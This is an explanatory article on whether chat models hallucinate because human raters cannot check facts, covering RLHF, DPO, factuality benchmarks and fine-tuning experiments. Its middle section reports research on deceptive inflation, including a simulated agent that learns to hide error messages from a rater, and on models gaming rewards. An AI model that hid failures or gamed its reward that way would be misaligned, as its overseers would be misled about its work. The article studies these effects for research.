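# Do language models hallucinate because human raters cannot check facts?

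## How chat models are trained and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models whose developers have trained them further to answer questions and follow instructions. They can state something false as fluently and confidently as something true, and researchers call such false statements hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes asking a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, an author of the company's research on the subject, and getting three different answers, all wrong.

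Developers train chat models partly by paying people to compare answers and then pushing the model towards the kind of answer those people prefer. One possible explanation of hallucination is that these people could not tell true answers from false ones and rewarded both. Judging this explanation requires knowing when and how anyone checks claims during training.

### Who judges truth at each stage

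In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across trillions of tokens, largely from the web. Nobody judges whether the text is true at this stage. OpenAI points out that the text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model sees only examples of fluent writing. In their survey of the field, *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) add that much of this text is fabricated, outdated or biased.

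A pretrained model continues text and does not yet answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush, then went on to write about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the numbering of the year 2009.

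Supervised fine-tuning turns a pretrained language model into an assistant by training it to imitate example answers. For this step of training InstructGPT, a 2022 model whose recipe later developers built on, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The training rewards the model for reproducing each example whether or not it is correct, so the accuracy of the examples depends on whoever writes them. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024 that Lambert helped to build, learned from about a million examples, most of them written by other models such as GPT-4o.

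Next, human raters compare or score the model's answers. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. This is the only stage of training at which a person reads the model's own claims and can mark down false ones. However, the instructions for labelling training data told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness, and the researchers reversed that order only for the final evaluations. Raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

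Rating every answer in a long training run by hand would cost too much, so developers train a reward model, a second network that learns from the raters' choices to score new answers in their place. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the difference between the scores stands for the log odds that a rater would prefer the first:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \log \frac{P(y_1 \text{ preferred})}{P(y_2 \text{ preferred})}$$

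This formula has no separate term for truth. A true claim scores higher than a false one only to the extent that raters favored true claims and the network learned what their choices were based on. InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by raters whose data was not used to train them.

In reinforcement learning, the chat model writes answers to new prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its fine-tuned starting point. Raters' comparisons, the reward model and reinforcement learning together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. It trains the chat model directly on the raters' pairs, raising the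 probability of the answer they chose and lowering that of the one they rejected, both relative to the starting model. DPO is much simpler to run, but it still depends on the raters' judgments. If raters missed a false claim, neither method adds any information about it beyond what the networks learned in pretraining.

For some tasks, a newer training stage removes the human judge. *Tulu 3* (2024), a technical report on the model of that name, calls this stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verification function replaces the reward model. In mathematics, for instance, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one, but does not check the surrounding text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes such rewards for mathematics, code and logic. Its developers did not use neural reward models for these tasks because, over a large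 training run, the model being trained tends to find ways to score well without doing the task well.

Developers use raters' preferences again afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to cover DeepSeek-R1, describes a last round of training for that model which added preference-based reward models for helpfulness and safety. Training methods have kept changing, and by September 2026 Lambert was describing several in which developers train a set of specialist models and then distil them into one. He also notes that the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of a leading commercial model's reward came from raters and how much from machine checks, which limits what they can infer from its errors.

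### Hallucination, abstention, calibration

A hallucination is a plausible, confidently stated claim that is false or has no support. There are two kinds, which differ in what a rater needs to catch them. A closed-domain hallucination contradicts or adds to a text that the user supplied in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that summarises a paragraph about a friend called Hill and renames him Lucas. Anyone with the paragraph can catch this mistake. An open-domain hallucination is a false claim about the world, made without a source text. For example, a model asked for the mother of Afonso II of Portugal names Queen Urraca of Castile, when the answer is Dulce of Barcelona. To catch this mistake, a rater has to know who Afonso's mother was or look it up.

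Definitions of "hallucination" vary considerably. Before chat models, the word mostly meant output that was nonsensical or unfaithful to a source text, which is close to the closed-domain sense. OpenAI now defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements. Zhang and colleagues also include contradictions within an answer, and they count every unverifiable statement about the world as a hallucination, while acknowledging that other researchers disagree. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts any answer a model gives when it should have abstained. One of its tests withholds all evidence and treats abstention as the only correct response, so even a correct answer from memory would count as a hallucination.

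These definitions leave open whether the model in any sense knew its claim was false. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to measure honesty, meaning the match between what a model states and what it believes. They saw no way to determine a model's beliefs, so they measured truthfulness instead.

Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) measured calibration in two ways in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They asked models to attach a percentage to each answer; a calibrated model that says 75% is right on 75% of those answers. They also asked each question 100 times and compared the frequency of the most common answer with how often that answer was correct. OpenAI's 2024 models consistently overstated their confidence when asked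 for a percentage. By the second measure, o1-preview, a reasoning model, was roughly calibrated. How often a model repeats an answer can evidently give information about its reliability that its stated confidence does not.

### Measuring long answers and short ones

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on it is of little use. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) break the answer into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and check each against a chosen source. An answer's score is the share of its atomic facts that the source supports, and a model's score is the average over the prompts it answers. They asked models for biographies of 183 people and used Wikipedia as the source. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, the ChatGPT of the time 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Scores were lower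 for obscure people and for facts late in the text. Those systems are now outdated, but the method is still in use, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) keeps the same two steps of extracting atomic facts and checking them.

FActScore has limitations that affect any comparison between models. It leaves out abstentions, and it measures precision but not recall, so a model can raise its score by saying less. A fact marked "unsupported" is also not necessarily false. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts and found that nearly a quarter were marked that way because a Wikipedia page did not mention something it should have mentioned if true, and a tenth were annotators' mistakes.

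SimpleQA, the benchmark that Wei and colleagues introduced, avoids these problems by asking only short questions with a single answer, such as who received a given engineering award in 2010. The researchers kept a question only if a second person independently gave the same answer and at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. The benchmark has 4,326 questions, and a language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Because the questions were chosen to be hard, scores are a poor guide to how often a model errs in ordinary use. Wei and colleagues estimated the benchmark's own error rate at about 3%. They wrote that it was an open question whether accuracy on short questions carries over to long answers. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) later reduced the benchmark to a cleaner set of 1,000 prompts, partly because some reference answers were wrong.

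### Why "hallucination rate" has several meanings

Suppose two models face the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them, getting 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on the other 35.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers out of all questions) | 60% | 55% | A |
| Errors out of all questions | 40% | 10% | B |
| Errors out of questions attempted | 40% | 15% | B |
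| Errors out of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 22% | B |
| Score: +1 if right, −1 if wrong, 0 for abstaining | 20 | 45 | B |

Model A knows slightly more, or guesses luckily, and wins only on accuracy. Any of the three error rows could be called the "hallucination rate". OpenAI uses the term for errors out of all questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 expert-level questions, uses it for errors out of questions not answered correctly. On that definition, a model that never abstains and never gives a partly correct answer has a rate of 100% even if it gets 99 answers right and one wrong. The rate describes what a model does when it lacks the answer, not the chance that a given answer is false.

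The size of the penalty in the last row is also arbitrary. Wei and colleagues discuss a penalty of nine points per error, under which a model avoids a negative score only if at least 90% of its attempts are right. Model A would then score −300 and model B −35, and a model that refused every question would outscore both.

Real systems with similar accuracy can have very different hallucination rates because some abstain more often. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports that two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, had the same share of answers in line with the facts (38.80%), but Llama hallucinated at a rate of 30.00% and Gemma at 58.67%, because Llama abstained more. The same paper warns that abstention has a drawback, since GPT-5-Mini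 declined about half its questions.

Jackson and colleagues told 36 models to answer only if confident. In their 2025 results, three of the models scored above zero on the plus-one, minus-one scale, so a model that always abstained would have come fourth. The best models have improved a great deal since. Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy. On this version, Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, at 54, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

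### The question and four answers to it

The best models produce confident falsehoods less often than before, but they still produce them. Do they do so because the raters who shaped their training could not check facts? The answer also bears on the evaluator-advantage explanation, the broader claim that RLHF worked because humans could judge the output of models less able than themselves.

The answer is yes on the verification-failure view, which holds that hallucination persists because raters reward false claims they cannot check. On the knowledge-gap view, the cause comes earlier, in supervised fine-tuning on answers that go beyond what the model knows, which teaches the model to answer beyond its knowledge. On the guessing-incentive view, hallucination persists because scoring gives a guess a better expected result than an abstention, as accuracy does for model A. On the detail-preference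 view, raters favour long, specific, confident answers whether or not they could check them, and hallucination grows as models learn to supply such answers.

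## The view that raters reward what they cannot check

The verification-failure view starts with a rater judging a claim outside their knowledge. Suppose two well-written answers describe a minor medieval battle, and one gives the wrong year. The rater does not know the year and has other comparisons to finish, so they pick the answer that reads better.

Raters do not mark an answer down for false claims they miss. Over thousands of such choices, the reward model therefore learns to give high scores to the qualities they do favour, such as fluency or a confident tone, and reinforcement learning produces more of them. This account does not require raters to be lazy or the model to intend to mislead. It also explains why models rarely admit ignorance. A rater who cannot tell that a complete answer is invented has little reason to prefer "I don't know", and InstructGPT's labelling instructions,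 which put helpfulness above truthfulness, gave raters even less reason to do so.

The view has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, pretraining leaves the model prone to falsehoods, and preference training fails to remove the ones raters miss. In the stronger version, preference training adds falsehoods, because the model drifts towards false claims that raters tend to miss. Evidence that raters make mistakes supports the weaker version, but the stronger version also needs evidence that the model learns to exploit those mistakes.

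### A small model of detection

A toy model, with numbers chosen purely for illustration, separates poor checking from poor treatment of abstention. Suppose a chat model's answer to a question is right with probability $p$. The rater accepts every right answer and catches a false one with probability $d$. An accepted answer earns 1, a caught falsehood earns 0, and an abstention earns $a$. The expected reward for answering is then

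$$p + (1-p)(1-d) = 1 - d(1-p)$$

Answering beats abstaining when this exceeds $a$, which rearranges to

$$p > 1 - \frac{1-a}{d}$$

The table gives the chance of being right above which a guess pays.

| Reward for abstaining | Raters catch every error ($d=1$) | Raters catch 80% ($d=0.8$) | Raters catch half ($d=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=0$ | Any chance above 0 | Always pays | Always pays |
| $a=0.4$ | 0.40 | 0.25 | Always pays |
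| $a=0.8$ | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the middle row, a model facing perfect raters does best to answer only when it has a better than 40% chance of being right. If raters catch 80% of errors, the threshold drops to 25%. If they catch half, the model always does better by guessing, because even an answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0.5 on average, compared with 0.4 for abstaining.

In the top row, abstaining earns no more than a caught falsehood, so a guess with any chance of success has a higher expected reward than abstaining, even when raters catch every error. Guessing can result either from poor checking (low $d$), as in the verification-failure view, or from poor scoring of abstention (low $a$), as in the guessing-incentive view. A generous reward for abstaining can also make up for poor checking, restoring a threshold of 60% even when raters miss half the errors.

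Real raters also reject some true answers. If they reject a share $f$ of them, the average reward gap between a true answer and a false one shrinks from $d$ to $d-f$, and their verdicts contain no other information about truth.

The model so far treats $d$ as fixed, and the ambitious version of the view depends on its falling during training. Given RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy (a policy is the model's way of choosing its outputs) gives each answer $y$ a probability proportional to

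$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the answer's probability before this stage, $r(y)$ its reward and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. Suppose a model can get a question wrong in two equally likely ways: by naming a famous person, which raters catch 90% of the time, or an obscure one, which they catch 50% of the time. Overall they catch 70% of its errors. With $\beta = 0.2$, training multiplies the odds of the obscure error against the famous one by $e^{(0.5-0.1)/0.2}$, or about 7.4. Obscure names now make up 88% of the errors, and the same raters, working just as hard, catch only 55%. A heavier penalty would slow this drift without reversing it.

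### Feedback from a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved a more general result about training on the judgments of people who see only part of what matters. In their setting, an AI system acts in a world it can observe fully, while the rater sees only part of it, such as a log file. They assume that a given state always produces the same observation. The rater judges an observation by the average value of the states that could lie behind it, weighted by how likely the rater believes each one is. The rater's choices are noisy but follow the same log-odds rule as the reward model, a property called Boltzmann rationality. Developers collect unlimited comparisons, then train as if the rater had seen everything.

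Several of these assumptions are favorable to RLHF, since real raters are less consistent, as Lang and colleagues acknowledge, and real datasets are finite. The failures they derive therefore come only from the raters' partial view, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not remove them.

Write $G(s)$ for the true value of a sequence of events $s$, $O(s)$ for what the rater sees of it, and $B(s' \mid O(s))$ for the rater's belief that $s'$ is what happened. The value that training infers, up to a constant, is

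$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Training thus pushes the system towards events that look good to the rater. Let $J$ be a policy's average true value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average apparent value. Lang and colleagues split the difference between them into overestimation, $E^+ = \max(0, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$, and underestimation, $E^- = \max(0, G - G_{\text{obs}})$. Averaged over everything a policy does,

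$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

The theorem compares a policy that is truly best with one that merely looks best, in cases where the two goals conflict. The one that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, so overestimation must rise, underestimation must fall, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation, in which the system looks better than the alternative partly because the rater overrates it more. They call the second overjustification, in which the system gives up real value to stop the rater underrating it. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next.

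Lang and colleagues' worked examples involve an AI agent that installs software while the rater reads the log. In one, the agent can suppress error messages. A rater who sees no message might suspect a hidden failure or assume that the agent never tried. If the rater tends to assume the agent never tried, training favours hiding errors. In the other example, a successful installation leaves no message by default. A rater who is too suspicious of missing messages teaches the agent to print long logs that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues confirmed these predictions in simulations with a synthetic rater. They also built the rater's exact beliefs into training, though nobody knows a real rater's beliefs so precisely. The agent then found the best policy in three of four test cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, but they attributed one of the three to luck.

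The result carries over to factual questions with some translation. The rater sees all of a chatbot's answer but not the fact it is about. If a true answer is worth 1 and a false one 0, average overestimation is $(1-p)(1-d)$, the share of answers that are false and accepted. Deceptive inflation then means that the rater accepts more false answers. The model need not know that they are false, because Lang and colleagues define deception by its effect on the rater's beliefs. The closest equivalent of overjustification would be an answer padded with reassurance that the user did not need.

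Lang and colleagues also show that the gap between true and apparent value disappears if the rater knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly from that knowledge. A rater who knew that a model invents most of its dissertation titles would mark down any title it gave, without looking it up. So even where raters cannot check a claim, they can do damage by trusting the model too much. But a rater who distrusts every unfamiliar claim will also mark down true ones.

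The theorem shows that an incentive exists, but not how large it is. It concerns the best policy under unlimited data, and real training falls well short of that. Lang and colleagues extend the argument to DPO and cite Wen and colleagues' 2024 experiments as evidence that training on limited human evaluation can produce misleading behaviour in practice.

### How well people check facts

The size of the effect depends on how often raters catch false claims. Much of the useful evidence comes from study participants and contracted annotators, who may work under different conditions from the people whose choices trained a commercial model.

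*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, asked 475 people on Prolific, a marketplace for research participants, to judge single sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given in late 2023 and early 2024. Participants could search the web. They spent an average of about two and a half minutes per sentence, although the researchers had told them to put quality ahead of quantity. They could skip a sentence or mark it as one they could not confidently assess, but the instructions asked them to try to avoid doing so. Similar instructions in preference training would lead raters to judge claims they knew too little about, and the reward model could not distinguish those judgments from informed ones.

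Individual ratings matched the labels of trained fact-checkers 75.1% of the time. Majority votes matched them 80.6% of the time according to the main text and 84.7% according to the appendix. These figures do not give $d$ directly, because if 80% of the sentences were true, a rater who approved all of them would be 80% accurate without catching any of the false ones. The scoring also counted "can't confidently assess" as an error, so it marked raters down for admitting doubt.

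Comparing two whole answers is closer to what raters do in RLHF. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had a model write two long factual answers to each prompt and then planted errors in one of them. Three non-expert annotators called 18% of the pairs ties. When they chose, they picked the answer without planted errors 76.83% of the time, or in about 63% of all comparisons. They preferred the answer with planted errors in about 19%.

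A reward model trained on such choices would still learn to reward accuracy. By the log-odds formula, winning 77% of comparisons corresponds to a score advantage of about 1.2. But a stylistic habit that won 77% of comparisons would give the same advantage, and an answer with enough such habits could outscore a more accurate one. Findeis and colleagues suggest that this happens because an annotator facing many factual statements can easily miss the single wrong one and judge the quality of the writing instead.

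Thorough checking takes far longer than raters usually have. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) paid three professional annotators to check claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. The annotators were given up to ten web pages from a search for each claim, but each judgment still took about three minutes, and three judgments per claim cost about $7.50. The answers averaged 11.3 claims, so one person would need about 34 minutes to check one. Checking four such answers, the fewest that InstructGPT's raters ranked for each prompt, would take more than two hours.

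Even then, the annotators could not settle 29% of the claims from the pages they had, more than twice the 13% they showed to be false. A conscientious rater would not have had enough evidence to reward or punish the unsettled claims. The difficulty was mostly in finding evidence. When two more annotators received the passage behind the original judgment for 50 of the claims, all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them.

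People also make mistakes with the relevant information in front of them. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, a 2025 study, crowdworkers marked errors in text that models had generated from structured data. The researchers re-examined 108 of these annotations and judged only 45.3% to be correct, although the workers had passed a qualification task. Some of the rest were partly correct or in the wrong category, and the researchers did not have a second person repeat their judgments. The figure covers only the errors workers marked, not those they missed. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that raters are reliable just because they have the source.

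#### Skill, pay and evidence

If raters miss errors because they do not care, paying for accuracy should help. Jain and colleagues offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. On the 280 sentences about which an AI fact-checker was least certain, accuracy was 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Showing raters search results and selected quotations, without a verdict, raised accuracy to 73.3%, a statistically significant increase.

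Practice helped more. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of participants, who by then had more experience of fact-checking, unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The search results and quotations no longer helped significantly, and adding the AI checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy on the hard sentences to 70.0%, from 74.1% unaided. Experienced raters thus catch more than novices, and results from one group of raters cannot safely be applied to another.

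Machine checkers that search the web have matched or beaten non-experts. Jain and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on fact-checks written by people. It scored 87.7% on the full set, but only 60.5% on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. In a separate comparison, the best AI judges with search reached about 81%, against just under 77% for the human annotators. Findeis and colleagues, who ran that comparison, had adapted SAFE, a program published in 2024 by Jerry Wei and others that splits an answer into individual facts and looks each one up. They note that SAFE's developers also found it sometimes outperformed non-expert annotators.

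"Cannot check" is too strong a phrase for many of the falsehoods that raters accept, because someone with more training or time could check them. In Jain and colleagues' study, trained people supplied the reference labels, and a program with a search tool came closer to those labels than ordinary participants did. Better-resourced rating would therefore catch many of these falsehoods. The claims that Niwa and colleagues' professionals could not settle are a harder problem.

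### Does noise wash out?

A defender of RLHF can reply that raters who are right three times in four still favour true claims overall. If their mistakes are random, a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons will average them out and learn to score true claims higher. It might even do so for claims no rater checked, using facts it learned in pretraining. For example, if it already represents the right year of the battle, it could learn from easy cases that raters dislike wrong years, then penalise a wrong year that every rater missed.

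The reply holds if raters' mistakes are random, but they probably aren't. Participants in Jain and colleagues' study were less accurate on sentences that were hard for the AI checker, and only 61.4% accurate on those it got wrong. If raters systematically miss a type of false claim, more comparisons only train the reward model to reproduce that error more precisely. The network's own knowledge might correct for this, but the rater studies cannot show whether it does, because none of them trained a chat model on the judgments it collected. These studies support the modest version of the view much better than the ambitious one.

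### What the view predicts

The view first predicts that models make more errors where checking is hard, so open-domain answers should contain more errors than closed-domain ones, and obscure details more than familiar ones. This is a weak test on its own, because the knowledge-gap view predicts the same pattern. Min and colleagues found more unsupported claims in biographies of obscure people, but pretraining data also contains less about them. A sharper test would compare claims that are equally unfamiliar to the model but differ in how easily a rater can look them up, before and after preference training. If raters are to blame, the difference in error rates between the two kinds of claim should grow during that training.

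Errors should also fall when raters receive evidence, as raters did in the training of WebGPT and GopherCite, two early systems that quoted sources to support their answers. On the detail-preference view, evidence should matter less, because raters would still choose the longer, more specific answer. On the knowledge-gap view, changing the fine-tuning examples would reduce errors even with the same raters and working conditions.

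Finally, errors should fall when a reliable checker replaces the raters, which in the toy model means setting $d$ to 1. The errors that remain depend on $a$. If a perfect checker gives an abstention zero, as it does a wrong answer, the language model should stop preferring falsehoods to truths it knows but keep guessing at questions it cannot answer. If it does keep guessing under accurate checking, that would support the guessing-incentive view. If it stops guessing without any change in the reward for abstaining, that would support the view discussed here.

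## The view that fine-tuning teaches models to answer beyond what they know

Before raters judge a model's answers, supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate example answers. On the knowledge-gap view, this earlier training causes some hallucination even if every example is true and raters can check every claim. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this case in a talk at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2023. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported his example, in which the fine-tuning data pair a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film with the correct answer, *Solo*. If the model did not learn that fact in pretraining, the example trains it to give an answer it has no basis for.

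The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, repeated the argument at greater length. He limited it to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge, which excludes requests to summarise a supplied text or write a story. He argued that when the model already knows the answer, imitation strengthens the existing link between question and answer. When it does not, it may memorise the new pair, which does little harm or good. But developers want a model to generalise from its examples, and a model that generalises from this one learns to produce something that looks like an answer.

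People who write training examples cannot see what the model knows, so they cannot avoid teaching it to answer beyond what it knows. For the same reason, they may attach "I don't know" to a question the model could have answered, which teaches it to refuse needlessly. Goldberg expected both errors in models that developers train to copy ChatGPT's answers. Such a model knows different facts from ChatGPT, so it learns to invent answers to questions that only ChatGPT could answer, and may learn to decline questions it could have answered itself. This kind of copying has since become common, and Tülu 3 is one example.

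Readers raised two objections in the comments on Goldberg's post. The first was that InstructGPT hallucinated less after supervised fine-tuning than before it. However, Ouyang and colleagues counted those hallucinations in closed-domain tasks, where the facts are in the prompt and Goldberg's argument does not apply. The second objection, which only an experiment could settle, was that if fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, the model will learn that the film is called *Solo*, as it would have in pretraining.

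### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this view on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had only been pretrained. They first worked out what the model knew, using questions from Wikidata, a database of facts. Each question had one short answer. For every question they wrote ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen worked examples. From each prompt they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 more sampled with some randomness, which came to 170 answers per question and more than 15 million in total.

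| Category | What the model answered | Example question and correct answer | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most likely answer right on all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Most likely answer right on some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Most likely answer always wrong, but a sampled answer sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
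| Unknown | Every answer wrong | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions, always paired with the correct answer. They trained the model on each set for up to 50 epochs (passes through the data) and tested it on separate questions. These models answered every question, so they used test accuracy to measure hallucination.

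The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the others. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten epochs, when the model could reproduce most of the Known examples (the other three categories) and few of the Unknown ones. If training stopped there, the Unknown examples did no measurable harm, since removing them beforehand gave almost the same accuracy. With longer training the model did learn them, and its test accuracy fell steadily as it did so. A simple linear formula accounted for 86% of the variation:

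$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples the model has learned to reproduce. If half the examples are Unknown, learning all of them lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points. For that mixture, measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training.

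Gekhman and colleagues held back seven types of fact from training, and accuracy on those also fell as the model learned Unknown examples, though the coefficient was smaller, at −3.0. Learning where a place is located made the model slightly worse at questions such as who founded an organisation. The researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning a general tendency to give answers its knowledge does not support, which is close to what Schulman had proposed.

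A tendency to guess at unknown answers does not obviously explain another of their results. When they trained the model on Unknown examples alone for 50 epochs, its accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell to 55.8%, from 95.6% at the best stopping point. These were questions it had reliably answered correctly before.

### Guessing or forgetting

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue that the model is forgetting facts it knew. They repeated the experiment on newer open models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the smallest model on 8,000 new facts, of which it learned about 95%. Its accuracy on held-back facts that it had known well peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points. When they trained it on familiar facts only, accuracy held steady. Their standard runs updated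 every parameter, which answers the objection to Goldberg.

Kaplan and colleagues then tested why. If fine-tuning teaches a general tendency to answer without knowledge, any unknown fact should have the same effect. If new facts overwrite similar old ones, only facts that resemble existing knowledge should do damage. They invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names combining pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds completely. With a million invented places, the realistic names cut accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the random identifiers cut it by no more than 4. Names that mixed real fragments with random characters fell in between, and forgetting increased the more similar the invented names were to real cities in the model's internal representations.

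They explain the pattern by treating the model as a memory that links a representation of each place, $k$, to an output direction for its country, $u$. One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the score of country $y$ as an answer about Milan by approximately

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\; k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how similar the two places look to the model. It is large for Bergadena and Milan, so the step pushes Milan towards Greece as well. For a random identifier it is close to zero, and Milan stays in Italy.

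This is good evidence against Schulman's mechanism as the explanation for lost facts, but weaker evidence against his main worry. Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model used to get right, so their experiment does not measure what a model does with a question it could never answer. A model might also learn to guess only about things that look like random identifiers, in which case the test with real cities would not detect the guessing.

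### What a model does with an unfamiliar question

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied the questions a model cannot answer. Their hypothesis starts from what a model can learn from an example whose content it does not know. It has no useful association between question and answer to strengthen, but it can still reduce its training loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. The best it can do is a single blind guess that ignores the question:

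$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $s_i$ the target answer or reward for example $i$. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on this guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta, with multiple-choice questions whose answers were A, B, C or D. In one training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were split equally between B and C, while the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over all four letters. The fine-tuned model answered familiar test questions sensibly, but as the questions became less familiar, its predictions drifted towards half B and half C. When the training set instead had an even spread of letters in the unfamiliar examples, the predictions drifted towards an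 even spread.

A second experiment used trivia questions. When the unfamiliar training questions kept their true answers, the model gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. When Kang and colleagues relabelled those training questions "I don't know", the model increasingly abstained instead. A control model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" answers scattered at random over familiar and unfamiliar questions, and it abstained at a rate that did not depend on familiarity. To learn when to abstain, a model has to be trained to abstain on the questions it cannot answer.

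This supports Schulman and Goldberg on the point that Kaplan and colleagues did not test. Training on correct answers to unfamiliar questions does teach a model to produce answers of that kind when it doesn't know the answer. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in models they trained by reinforcement learning, which guessed when abstaining earned no more reward than a wrong answer. They also found that a reward model whose unfamiliar training examples were all true learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores, whether or not the claims were true.

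### More accurate examples, less accurate models

Chat models write paragraphs, which are very different from short trivia answers. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran a pilot study on biographies, again with Llama 2 7B. They tried to make the model more accurate by training it on better answers than its own. To get these answers, they had the pretrained model write biographies of 500 people using a search tool that fetched relevant text. They evaluated every version of the model with FActScore on 183 other people.

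| Version of Llama 2 7B | FActScore | Correct / false facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.1 | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Pretrained, with search | 55.4 | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on its own answers | 37.9 | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on the answers written with search | 35.7 | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO, choosing between its own answers by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO, preferring answers written with search to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 / 34.9 |

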